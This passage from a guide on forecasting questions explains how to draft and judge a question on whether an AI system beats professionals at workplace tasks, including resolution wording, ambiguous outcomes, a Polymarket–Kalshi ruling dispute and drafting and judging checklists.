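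The question should specify whether it is about the true answer or the published result. When a question names a source, Metaculus assumes it is about the "true answer" unless the author stresses otherwise, so the draft says that it resolves according to the published result. Without those words, a forecaster who had bet on no could reasonably argue that 56 out of 60 doesn't settle the question.

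### When the text gives no clear answer

Suppose the judge learns that three of the 60 tasks had corrupted files, and that the AI had won all three. It now has 53 wins on 57 valid tasks, or 93%. Read literally, the draft requires at least 54 wins, so the answer is no. But the obvious purpose of that requirement was to set a 90% threshold, which would make the answer yes.

*Zvi's Manifold Markets House Rules*, a question-setter's published policy, settles fully ambiguous cases by the spirit of the question and by what traders could reasonably have expected. This favours a yes resolution here, because forecasters would have seen 54 out of 60 as another way of writing 90%. A better draft would avoid the problem by having the professionals also do ten reserve tasks, which could replace any faulty ones in a fixed order.

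A judge also shouldn't copy another platform's ruling on what looks like the same event. *It's Not on the House*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes bets on who would perform at the Super Bowl. Cardi B briefly danced and mouthed lyrics in the half-time show, but had no microphone and didn't audibly sing. Polymarket ruled that this was a performance, while its competitor Kalshi interpreted its own terms more conservatively.

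### Checklist for drafting

1. Decide whether the question is about ability, replacing staff or the job market, and put that purpose in the text.
2. Name the occupation, the year of the job and the source of the tasks. State whether each task or each hour counts equally.
3. Specify the professionals' experience, their number, how the organiser recruits and pays them, and whether they know the employer.
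4. List the tools, documents, help, time and money that each side may use.
5. Define a win on a single task, including any errors that lead to an automatic loss.
6. Fix the number of runs and say which ones count.
7. Write the threshold as a whole number of tasks, and say whether the measured share or its interval decides.
8. Name the organiser and the judge, with a replacement for each. The question's author should be neither.
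9. Give absolute dates, with a time zone, for the AI's release, the evidence and the ruling.
10. Add reserve tasks and a rule for what happens if no result appears.
11. Check that the title claims no more and no less than the criteria.
12. Give several people the draft and a few invented results, some of them borderline. If their verdicts differ, rewrite the clause responsible. A small reward for finding loopholes helps, and Gil notes that Polymarket has paid hundreds of dollars for them.
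13. Once people have made forecasts, leave the criteria alone. If they turn out to be badly flawed, open a corrected question beside the old one.

### Checklist for judging

1. Work from the text that forecasters saw, including any dated clarifications.
2. Confirm that the tested system was on sale in time and that both sides worked under the stated conditions.
3. Look for faulty tasks among the AI's wins as well as its losses.
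4. Apply the threshold without rounding.
5. If the text gives no answer, choose the reading that forecasters could most reasonably have expected, and annul the question only if there isn't one.
6. Publish the reasons and allow a fixed period for objections before the ruling becomes final.
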